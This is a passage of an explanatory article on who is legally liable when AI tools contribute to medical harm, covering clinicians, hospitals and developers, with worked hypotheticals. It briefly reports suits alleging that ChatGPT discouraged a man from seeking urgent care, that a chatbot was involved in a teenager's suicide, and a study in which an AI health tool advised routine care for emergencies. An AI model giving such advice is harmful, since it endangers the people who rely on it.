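# Liability for AI-Assisted Medical Decisions and Whether Health Care Firms Escape Accountability

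## Who can be held responsible when a patient is harmed

Injury law determines who pays when AI software contributes to a diagnosis, a prescription or an insurance decision and the patient is harmed. Liability may fall on the clinician who used the software, the hospital that installed it, the company that built it and, if the harm comes from a refusal to pay for care, the insurer. Most of the rules are far older than the software. If they let a health care firm pay little or nothing for the harm it causes, a further question is whether patients and other customers hold it accountable in other ways, such as by going elsewhere.

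In the United States, these rules belong mainly to tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to a person or property. State judges developed most of this law case by case, and legislatures have since added statutes. The injured person, the plaintiff, sues, usually for money, and must show that each part of the claim is more probable than not. This is a much lower standard than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" used in criminal cases. Juries decide tort cases in the United States, while judges decide them in most other countries with English-derived law. The vast majority of suits settle before trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*.

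### One scan, three defendants

In a hypothetical case, a woman slips on ice, hits her head and goes to the emergency department with a headache. An AI tool analyzes her CT scan and flags a possible bleed inside the skull. The radiologist mistakes the blood, which appears as a bright spot, for a harmless calcium deposit, overrules the flag and reports a normal scan. The woman goes home, the bleed grows overnight, and she survives with one side of her body paralyzed. Her loss is $4 million, made up of $3 million for care and lost earnings and $1 million for pain and suffering.

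The patient has three possible defendants and can sue them all at once. She can sue the radiologist for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional in treating a patient, and the hospital both for the radiologist's negligence and for its own. She can sue the developer, the company that built or sold the tool, for negligence or for a defective product. She cannot sue the tool itself because software is not a legal person. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) notes that no jurisdiction has fully granted it that status.

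The strength of each claim depends on what went wrong. Here the tool was right, so the radiologist is the obvious defendant and the claim against the developer is weak. If the tool had missed the bleed and the radiologist had accepted its result, the claim against the developer would be much stronger.

### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it makes a person liable if it causes injury. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

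Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish in medicine. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient a duty of care. Doctors owe more than the ordinary care a motorist owes a pedestrian, because the law expects them to meet the prevailing standard of their profession.

The standard of care is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and breach means falling below it. The test is objective, so a radiologist who did his best can still fail it. But a mistake alone does not prove a breach. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on English law, states that a doctor is liable for an unreasonable choice, and that a choice can be wrong without being unreasonable. So proving that the spot was blood is not enough. The woman's lawyers also need expert witnesses to testify that a competent radiologist,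 with that spot and that flag on the screen, would have looked again, compared an older scan or ordered another one.

Courts have traditionally based the standard of care on custom, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of judge-made law, moved away from that approach. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in the *JAMA* article *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, explain that the revised standard requires the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances, and that it lets juries in some cases override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. This could matter a good deal for new AI tools. If most radiologists habitually dismiss AI flags at a glance, a court that follows custom will tend to protect them, whereas a jury under the revised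 standard could find them careless. States can adopt or ignore the change, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Under either standard, a doctor can be blamed for rejecting or following AI advice, depending on whether it proves right.

Causation has two parts. The injury must not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Many sympathetic cases run into difficulty on the first part. If surgery that evening would have given the woman a 70 percent chance of avoiding paralysis, she can argue that a correct reading would probably have prevented it. If the chance was 40 percent, she cannot, and under the ordinary rule, which some states relax, she loses even if the radiologist was plainly careless. The second part is easier for her because a radiologist should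 anticipate that a missed bleed may grow. It would be harder to prove if her injury had come from a car hitting her on the way home.

The last element is damage. If the bleed had cleared up by itself, she would have no claim, no matter how sloppy the reading was. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the losses the injury caused and can include money for pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages only for egregious conduct.

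### The hospital's two kinds of liability

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit at work. If a radiologist employed by a hospital negligently misreads a scan, the hospital is liable for the same damages as the radiologist, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This claim against the hospital fails if the radiologist was not negligent.

However, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the ordinary rule that makes employers liable for their employees does not apply to them. A patient can often still hold the hospital liable by showing that it presented the doctor as its own and that she relied on that appearance. Someone who arrives at an emergency department with a head injury, for example, does not choose the radiologist or ask who employs them.

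A hospital can be held directly liable for its own carelessness. Hospitals already have a duty to check doctors' competence before admitting them to the staff and periodically afterward. Lawyers can argue for a similar duty over software, since the hospital is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. That duty could include asking how the developer tested the tool and on what sort of patients, tracking errors after installation, and telling radiologists what to do when they disagree with the tool. If the tool had produced dozens of false alarms a day for months, and the hospital knew and left it running, a radiologist's quick dismissal of one more flag would look partly like the hospital's failure. Courts seem unlikely to require hospitals to supervise every AI recommendation as it appears, which would be much harder to do.

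### The developer and the defective product

The woman can sue the developer for ordinary negligence, which has the same four elements, if it designed or tested the tool carelessly. She can also try product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. In its classic form this is strict liability, so she need not prove that anybody was careless. She must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect injured her. One rationale for strict liability, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured person can.

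The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into three kinds, which translate to a scan-reading tool roughly as follows:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. The hospital receives a corrupted copy of the software that skips the last few images of every scan.
- A design defect is in the plan itself, so every copy has it. The developer trained the tool mostly on younger patients, and it misses bleeds in older ones.
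- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or disclose a risk. The developer knows that the tool does badly on scans blurred by movement and leaves this out of the manual.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observes that the American Law Institute kept strict product liability for manufacturing defects but set a lower standard, "reasonably safe", for design and warning defects. Most complaints about medical AI will concern design or warnings, so it will be hard to avoid arguing about how reasonable the developer was. It is also unsettled whether an AI application counts as a "product" at all. Many courts have historically confined product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains.

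In the hypothetical case, the developer's tool raised the alarm, so the woman needs a less direct theory of liability against the developer. She could argue that the design produced so many false alarms that any sensible radiologist would stop heeding them. She would then have to address causation, because the radiologist's own decision came between the alarm and her injury.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

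All of this assumes that a radiologist makes the final decision. An assistive system advises a clinician, who decides before anything reaches the patient, whereas an autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a clinician first reviewing each output.

The American Medical Association classifies software a little differently, using three categories in *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that American doctors use for billing. Assistive software points out relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a clinician. Augmentative software calculates something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches an interpretation by itself. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gives computer-aided detection on medical images as an example of the assistive category and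 an automated retinal exam as an example of the autonomous one.

The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it. At Level II, the software gives the clinician a chance to stop an action before it goes ahead, for example through an alert. At Level III, the software acts automatically and continues unless a clinician steps in. The Association revised these definitions in May 2026, effective January 1, 2027. They set the language used for billing and do not assign liability. For identifying a defendant, Level I software is assistive because a person still decides, while Level III software is autonomous. Level II software could be either, depending on whether anyone looks at the alert in time.

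In the same case, a tool that clears scans by itself could miss the bleed, and the woman could be sent home without anyone else reading the images that night. No radiologist would have misjudged anything. Iong would keep clinicians responsible for decisions they make with assistive systems, but shift liability toward the enterprises behind the system as it becomes more autonomous. The developer could be held liable under product liability law, but this is harder when a system keeps learning after the sale, because the developer can argue that the fault developed later. Alternatively, the hospital could be held liable for the system as it would be for an employee. That gives the patient a solvent defendant and the hospital a strong reason to vet what it buys, though it may also deter hospitals from using helpful tools. AJMC (2026), a trade outlet covering managed care, reports that American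 malpractice doctrine still generally assigns negligence liability to physicians even when AI is involved, that hospitals may share it, and that vendors' exposure is limited.

### What liability is for

The most obvious purpose of liability is compensation. The woman needs $3 million for care and lost earnings, and somebody should provide it, but lawsuits are a poor way to make that happen. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. made this point in 1881, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasons. Tort suits take a great deal of time and money to argue, and they compensate people only when whoever injured them was at fault and can afford to pay, so a patient with the same injury and nobody to blame gets nothing.

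Deterrence is meant to prevent future harm. A hospital that expects to pay for missed bleeds has a reason to spend money on preventing them. Some economists of law go so far as to treat the payment to the patient as incidental, a reward for the trouble of suing.

The third purpose of liability is to make someone answer for the decision. Legal philosophers such as Ernest Weinrib object that incentives cannot explain why this defendant must pay this patient. A public fund could cover her care and a fine could deter the hospital without anyone answering to her for what happened. A lawsuit lets her claim that the radiologist wronged her and therefore owes her something.

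A country can pursue these purposes separately. New Zealand replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public insurance scheme, which pays injured people without finding anyone at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on AI agents, uses "net" for no-fault funds of this kind, "stick" for ordinary lawsuits, and "carrot" for immunity given to firms that accept duties such as outside audits.

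A firm can also escape some purposes of liability but not others. If the hospital has agreed to cover the developer's legal losses, the patient is compensated, but the developer has little reason to improve the tool. If the hospital's insurer settles quietly, she is compensated but never learns why the radiologist ignored the tool's flag. A developer that nobody can sue owes her no compensation, but a regulator may still be able to pull its product from the market, which provides some deterrence.

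### How firms come to pay less than the harm they cause

"Limited liability" usually refers to shareholders, who generally do not owe a corporation's debts, including debts from its unlawful acts, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Limited Liability*. The corporation itself still owes those debts in full.

The phrase is used more broadly here to mean any rule or arrangement under which a firm pays less than the harm it causes. The five main forms treat the woman's $4 million quite differently. Both the woman and the dollar limits in the table are invented.

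| Form | How it works | What happens to her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | A legal rule bars a whole class of lawsuits | She gets nothing from the immune defendant |
| Damages cap | The law sets a maximum, often only for pain and suffering | A $250,000 cap on pain and suffering leaves her $3.25 million |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law under which she would sue | She may lose her claim against the developer and keep those against the radiologist and hospital |
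| Contract terms | A customer gives up claims in advance, or one firm agrees to pay another's losses (an indemnity clause) | Under an indemnity clause she can collect in full while the developer pays nothing |
| Too little money | The firm loses in court and cannot pay | A developer with $500,000 in assets and insurance pays $500,000 |

Three of these are acts of government, which voters can at least find out about, but contract terms are private. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends that health care organizations negotiate licensing agreements with developers carefully to reduce their own risk. Patients take no part in those negotiations and will probably never see the contract.

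Lawyers call a firm "judgment proof" when it has too little for a winning plaintiff to collect. A law-and-economics encyclopedia hosted by FindLaw notes that shareholders' protection from liability allows firms to become judgment proof. A small developer can sell a tool to hundreds of hospitals with very little capital. If it loses a large case, it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and the injured patient can seek the rest only from the radiologist and the hospital.

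## Malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals that use AI

A malpractice suit over AI-assisted care is mostly about breach, which depends on what a careful doctor would have done with the tool's advice or, if the doctor didn't use the tool, whether a careful doctor would have. Courts have said very little about either question, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about drugs, X-rays and tugboats.

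### Eight combinations of advice and action

Much of the later debate starts from a scheme in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), published in *JAMA*. The scheme sorts cases by the combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Does the AI recommend standard care, meaning what doctors ordinarily do for the condition? Is the recommendation right for this patient? Does the doctor follow it?

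In a hypothetical case, a drug's usual dose is 10 milligrams, and an AI recommends either 10 or 50. The patient is cured if she receives the right dose and injured if she receives the wrong one.

| AI recommends | Right for this patient | Doctor gives | Likely result under existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (standard) | 10 mg | 10 mg | No injury, no liability |
| 10 mg (standard) | 10 mg | 50 mg | Injury, doctor liable |
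| 10 mg (standard) | 50 mg | 10 mg | Injury, doctor not liable |
| 10 mg (standard) | 50 mg | 50 mg | No injury, no liability |
| 50 mg (nonstandard) | 50 mg | 50 mg | No injury, no liability |
| 50 mg (nonstandard) | 50 mg | 10 mg | Injury, doctor not liable |
| 50 mg (nonstandard) | 10 mg | 50 mg | Injury, doctor liable |
| 50 mg (nonstandard) | 10 mg | 10 mg | No injury, no liability |

In half the rows, the doctor is not liable because the patient is not harmed. In the other half, liability depends entirely on the dose the doctor gave. A doctor who gave 10 milligrams is safe from liability and one who gave 50 is not, whatever the AI recommended, because the court compares the doctor's care with accepted practice, which the AI's advice did not change. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore does best to use AI only to confirm what she already meant to do. But the most valuable advice may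 be a dose that no colleague would have suggested, such as the 50 milligrams. Using AI only for confirmation could forfeit the benefit of a system that outperforms people, as the trade outlet MedTech Dive noted in its summary of the article.

Price and colleagues expected the law to change faster for some doctors than for others. If competent colleagues come to rely on a tool, relying on it becomes accepted practice, and a doctor who followed a mistaken recommendation of 50 milligrams has a defense. Mock jurors in later experiments already treated that doctor more leniently than the scheme does. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predicted that reliance on AI would probably become a defense "well before" courts held doctors liable for rejecting it, so a doctor who rejected a correct recommendation of 50 milligrams and gave the usual 10 should stay protected from liability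 for longer. One reason is that many states protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts, even after most have abandoned it.

The scheme suits drugs and doses better than scans. Radiologists customarily look at every image, compare it with an older scan if there is one, and deal with the alerts, but they have no customary answer to whether a bright spot on a CT image is blood. So the radiologist who dismissed the flag in the case of the woman with the head injury cannot argue that he followed standard care while the software departed from it. He has to show that he looked carefully enough. Doctors who reject AI advice therefore have much weaker protection in diagnosis than the table suggests.

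### Custom and the reasonable physician

When doctors become legally obliged to use AI depends partly on whether their state applies the custom test or the reasonable-physician test. The reasonable-physician test, like the American Law Institute's revised standard, lets a jury find a customary practice careless.

Outside medicine, American courts stopped treating custom as a complete defense long ago. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, trace the change to the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which Judge Learned Hand held that it was negligent to send a tugboat up the Atlantic coast in 1928 without a working radio to receive storm warnings. Carrying a radio was not yet the custom. Hand's answer was that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. In a later case, *Carroll Towing*, he gave the idea a form that lawyers now call the Hand formula. Leaving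 out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm it would prevent × size of that harm.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI reader costs $20 per head scan, counting the time radiologists spend on its false alarms, and prevents one $4 million injury in every 20,000 scans. The expected gain is $200 per scan, so going without the tool is negligent. If it prevents one such injury in 400,000 scans, the gain is $10 and going without is reasonable. Juries do not usually do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides make similar arguments about costs and benefits.

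Courts deferred to custom for much longer in medical cases. By about 2000, according to a count quoted by Froomkin and colleagues, a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom, and nine more had rephrased their standard in terms of the reasonable physician. By 2009 almost half the states had adopted a reasonable-care standard. In a famous early case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Other courts did not follow *Helling* directly.

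Under the custom test, a radiologist who works without AI faces little risk of liability while most radiologists do the same, but her risk grows once most of them no longer do. Expert witnesses will dispute when that change happened, and the answer may differ between fields such as mammography and psychiatry. Under the reasonable-physician test, the risk arises earlier, because a patient's lawyer can point to a cheap, proven tool that hardly anyone uses yet.

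### Is it negligent to ignore a better machine?

Froomkin and colleagues argue that existing law will eventually force doctors to use AI. They assume that some system becomes measurably better than doctors at a diagnostic task, making fewer errors of one kind (missed disease or false alarms) without making more of the other. Courts already expect doctors to keep up with breakthrough technology. Diagnostic software also avoids the usual obstacles to adoption, since a clinic can send its images to a computer elsewhere and doesn't need a costly machine on site or a surgeon trained in a new technique. A doctor or hospital that doesn't use the system and misses a diagnosis will therefore face a strong negligence claim, and insurers and hospitals will soon insist that doctors use it.

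They worry that doctors will then stop overriding the better machine, because doing so carries what they call "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would need fewer specialists, fewer people would learn the skill, and eventually nobody would be left who could notice the machine's mistakes. They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis, and accept that this would be expensive.

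The history they cite supports the direction of the change they predict better than its speed. In 1910 a Washington court treated X-rays as a matter of extreme care and did not consider a doctor automatically negligent for omitting one. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could by itself support a claim, and by 1961 the requirement was clearly established for injuries generally. The automated defibrillator took about ten years to go from the first clinical articles to the standard for first responders. Electronic fetal monitoring is the awkward example, because malpractice verdicts against doctors continued even after later studies undermined early evidence suggesting that it would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy.

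The assumption that the machine is superior seems much more plausible than it did in 2019. Whatcott (2026), in *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, discusses a *Science* paper in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed two attending emergency physicians at listing possible diagnoses for 76 cases from a Boston hospital. He objects that the test was retrospective and used only text. Since o1 dates from 2024 and newer models are stronger, raw ability is probably no longer the weak point of the assumption. But a plaintiff still needs evidence that a particular tool works better than doctors in ordinary use on patients like her.

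That gap is central to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, which rejects the idea that better statistics alone can create a duty to use AI. A doctor cannot tell from a tool's better average whether a particular output is right, and some groups of patients may do worse with the tool even if results improve overall. The article cites research in which machine-learning models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. It would recognize a duty to use AI only where an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information to judge its advice. There are also practical obstacles, since England's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary, and no individual doctor can complete these between appointments.

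The article also describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI did better than either alone. Froomkin and colleagues allow for this result. As long as the combination works best, a careful doctor will consult the tool and keep thinking, and a duty to consult it is much easier to defend than a duty to obey it.

Causation is also difficult for a patient whose doctor never used AI, because she has to prove that the tool would probably have caught the problem. If the hospital kept her scan and the developer kept the version of the software sold at the time, an expert can run that version on the scan. If the developer has since retrained the system, a correct result from the current version is weak evidence that the earlier one would have caught the problem.

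No American court appears to have held a doctor negligent merely for failing to consult an AI. The most likely early case is a narrow one in which the hospital had already installed a validated tool and the doctor did not use it, though she could have opened it in seconds.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Doctors often say they lose either way. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, call this a "double bind" because doctors bear responsibility under American malpractice law whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful AI advice. This describes diagnosis better than treatment. It somewhat overstates the law on treatment, since under the scheme of Price and colleagues a doctor who refuses an unusual treatment and gives the usual one is fairly safe.

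A doctor who rejects an AI warning leaves a record of doing so. Without the tool, the woman's lawyers would need an expert to say that a careful radiologist would have noticed the blood, but now they can also show the jury a timestamped alert that her radiologist closed. Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

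A doctor who accepts wrong advice from an AI system must instead explain why she accepted it, which is hard because neural networks seldom produce explanations that a person can follow. Froomkin and colleagues point out that she may be able to tell the court little more than how often the system is right overall. Whether a doctor accepts or rejects the advice, the sensible precaution is to write down at the time what she saw and why she agreed or disagreed, but this takes minutes that many doctors do not have.

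How much checking a court expects may also depend on who chose the tool. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, asked eight American health lawyers to write memos on invented cases. In their analysis, a doctor whose hospital requires a tool has less of a duty to investigate how it works than a doctor who picked it herself. The views of eight lawyers don't establish how a court would rule, but the distinction is a natural one for a defense lawyer to draw.

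Hospitals can make it impossible for doctors to properly check an AI system's output. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast and accurate system, switches its doctors to reviewing the output, and then gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker. Most of the doctors would end up approving whatever the system produces. If a doctor still carries the blame, she becomes a "liability sponge", a borrowed term for a person who is held responsible for a machine's mistakes and so shields the hospital and the developer.

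*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws protecting doctors who used an AI product as intended. It also wanted hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require a product that then causes harm. A proposal in Utah would create a legal presumption in clinicians' favor. The Association represents doctors, who would benefit from such protections, but making the organizations that require a product responsible for harm would at least leave patients with someone to sue.

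### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be careless when it chooses an AI tool, sets it up, installs updates or monitors its performance.

Courts have been cautious about holding hospitals liable for the choice of a medical product. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, the appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a product that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants. The court also worried that hospitals would spend heavily on repeating federal regulators' work with much less data. That concern also applies to AI, but less strongly when no regulator has reviewed the software.

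Patients have a stronger claim when they allege poor maintenance, as the Georgia Court of Appeals' decision in *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014) illustrates. Ambrose had surgery on a ruptured disk in 2010. The surgeon used a microscope whose software controlled powerful xenon lamps, and the light burned Ambrose's back. Ambrose did not accuse the surgeon of anything, but alleged that the hospital had supplied unsafe equipment, failed to update the software and failed to warn the surgeon of the risk.

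Georgia requires anyone who sues for professional malpractice to file a sworn statement from an expert with the complaint. Ambrose did not file one, so the trial judge dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed because malpractice concerns decisions that need professional skill and judgment, whereas failing to provide proper equipment can be ordinary negligence, which requires no such statement. The case did not involve AI, and the court did not decide whether the hospital was at fault or whether updating the microscope would have prevented the burn. At that stage, it had to read the complaint in the way most favorable to Ambrose.

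Even so, the distinction it drew is useful. A technician who forgets to install a corrected version of scan-reading software, or who sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody opens, has made no medical judgment. Deciding how sensitive to make the alarm is closer to a medical judgment, because a more sensitive alarm misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms, and a court might well want an expert to address that choice.

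Monitoring matters because AI tools can become less accurate even when no one changes them. Froomkin and colleagues note that a system can perform worse on data from a different hospital, from aging equipment, or from a new and better scanner. A hospital that replaces its CT machines and never rechecks the software has skipped an obvious precaution, and its internal records could become the main evidence against it. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (July 2026) reported a suit by the clinic's former AI compliance lead, who alleges that staff evaded AI rules and masked worrying error rates. The allegations are unproven, and the suit concerns her dismissal rather than an injured patient, but a malpractice lawyer would want to see those error rates.

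Hospital executives seem well aware of this. In October, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reported that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will be responsible for AI agents. "Right now it's the health system," Anderson said.

### England and Germany

English law gives more weight to professional opinion. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* sets out the two leading cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and he was badly injured. He lost his claim because a responsible body of doctors accepted the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. A radiologist who overrides an AI flag can therefore defend himself by showing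 that respectable colleagues would have done the same, but the judge may find their reasoning indefensible. A judge rejected such reasoning in *Marriott* (1999), where a family doctor had not sent a patient with a head injury back to hospital. The risk was small, but the possible harm was grave and a check was available.

Official guidelines may determine the outcome of many AI malpractice cases in England. Doctors who follow guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence have strong evidence that they acted reasonably, and those who depart from it need to explain why. If the guidance recommends an AI tool, ignoring the tool without a reason becomes legally risky. Courts can also draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep or disclose records under its control, so a hospital does not necessarily benefit from keeping no logs of its AI.

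Germany's Civil Code requires treatment to meet the generally recognized professional standards of the time. German courts usually appoint the medical expert, and judges rely heavily on that expert's report. In the United States, each party hires its own expert. A German case may therefore depend largely on one specialist's view of whether the profession has accepted a tool. Giorgetti and colleagues observe that, depending on the European country, the expert may come from the relevant specialty or from legal medicine, where AI has received little attention.

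The German code also eases the patient's burden of proof. It presumes an error when the harm came from a risk that the provider could fully control, and it presumes that a gross error caused the harm. A patient injured because a clinic neglected a software update could try to use the first presumption. It is much less clear whether an unexplained mistake by a neural network counts as a fully controllable risk.

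### How many suits there are

Nobody has published a reliable count of malpractice claims caused by AI, and hardly any publicly known suits from 2025 or 2026 centered on a doctor's use of AI. The suits that reach the news are mostly about other issues. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a Florida man who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, saying that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs. *AI surgery tool blamed for injuring patients instead of helping heal them*, which relays reporting by Reuters, covers suits alleging that adding AI made the TruDi surgical navigation system less safe, including claims by patients who suffered strokes. A survey of injury cases over software in general found only 51.

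Malpractice insurers hold better data, but what they publish does not answer the question. Candello (2025), which runs a national database of malpractice claims, examined more than 12,000 cases related to diagnosis to see where AI might reduce harm, not to count the harm it causes. *Industry and Company News*, from The Doctors Company, a large American insurer of doctors, reports that claims have begun to rise slowly after two flat decades, but does not attribute the rise to AI.

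Many of the remaining claims end in settlements, which produce no judgment explaining who was at fault and often have confidential terms. An insurer may file a case under "missed diagnosis" whether or not software contributed. If the chart does not mention an AI tool, the patient's lawyer may never learn that one was used. Claims also take years to close, so most injuries from tools that hospitals installed in 2025 will not appear in the data for some time.

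Marketing sites fill the gap with impressive figures, which deserve distrust. AI Standard of Care's *AI misdiagnosis case tracker* lists a $7.1 million verdict for a woman in Erie, Pennsylvania, who went blind after a radiologist missed blood clots in her brain. The entry describes AI products that "are marketed to detect" such findings but doesn't indicate that anyone used one.

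## Product liability claims against AI developers

A patient who sues a developer faces obstacles that do not exist in a suit against a doctor. She may have to persuade a court that software is a product, identify what was wrong with it, and show that the developer failed to warn the right people. Federal law protects some makers of medical devices from such suits altogether. Even if she overcomes these obstacles, the developer will blame the clinician who made the final decision.

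Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in medicine and elsewhere. The Stanford HAI brief on their work sorts the medical claims by what the software did. When software manages care or resources, such as a system for entering doctors' orders, patients sue the developer over the software's design or the hospital over its upkeep. When doctors consult software when choosing a diagnosis or treatment, patients sue the developer for the error or the doctor for relying on it. The remaining claims concern software inside devices such as implants, surgical robots and infusion pumps. In one such case, a mistake in reprogramming a pump gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine.

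Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show that software had made an error but not how or why. Plaintiffs also had difficulty proving that a doctor should have distrusted a particular output, because AI performs differently for different groups of patients. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a simple program may also apply to a neural network. Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to vary by state and with the developers' private contracts. Their sample consists of written decisions and leaves out cases that settled without one, so it shows what is argued in court but not how often patients get paid.

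### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. If a court treats software as a service or as information, the patient can still sue the developer for negligence, which is harder to prove.

Courts were long reluctant to call software a product because it is intangible, users license it or get it free, and its failures resemble bad service. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) notes that most American decisions up to then took this view. In a well-known older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product, like the charts. On that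 reasoning, a program that outlines a bleed on a CT scan looks like a chart, while a chatbot that discusses headaches in prose looks more like the mushroom book.

Lanphear, a product liability lawyer writing for the defense side in 2026, describes how courts are moving away from the older view. In 2023 a federal court in California heard claims that social media had addicted teenagers. It examined the apps feature by feature and let design claims proceed over functions such as parental controls, because each resembled something tangible. In 2024 a federal court in Florida considered the dating app Grindr as a whole and held that it was a product because its maker had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it. Lanphear objects that the same is true of books and newspapers. Other courts let plaintiffs sue over how an app works but not over what it expresses.

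A federal judge in Florida applied that distinction to a chatbot in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the company behind the chatbot he had been using. The judge let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

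The distinction between content and design is hard to apply to medical advice. If a chatbot tells someone with a blood clot to rest at home, the statement is content, but the chatbot's lack of a mechanism for recognizing emergencies and telling users to get help is arguably design. The lawyers for the Florida man who sued OpenAI over a clot in his lungs have an obvious reason to focus their complaint on design. Developers may also claim free-speech protection for the software itself. In *Defense Distributed* (2026), which Lanphear cites, a federal appeals court held that such protection for computer code depends on the facts and context, so courts are unlikely to treat this defense the same way for all medical AI.

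### Finding the defect

Most states also expect the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, according to the Stanford HAI brief. This can be harder with a neural network than with a ladder, because an expert may have to build the alternative rather than point to a missing brace.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 head scans show a bleed, and that a tool misses 20 of them and raises 300 false alarms. The patient's expert proposes a more sensitive setting that would miss only 10 bleeds but raise 900 false alarms. The developer will answer that radiologists would soon stop paying attention to the alarms, because each extra bleed found would come with 60 extra false alarms. The patient has a much better argument if the expert can retrain the model on more scans of older people and get a version that misses 10 bleeds with the same 300 false alarms. But retraining requires access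 to the developer's code and training data, and a good deal of money.

Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test may suit plaintiffs better for AI that patients use directly. Lanphear mentions a *Nature Medicine* study in which an AI health tool sometimes recommended routine care for simulated emergencies. Plaintiffs will cite such research, but they must still show that the same weakness affected the advice they received.

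The most detailed ruling on defective medical software is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case involved an ordinary ordering system without AI. In April 2016, Alexandria Booth, a surgeon at Virginia Hospital Center, removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. Booth wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously after the operation, with an alarm if it fell. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus.

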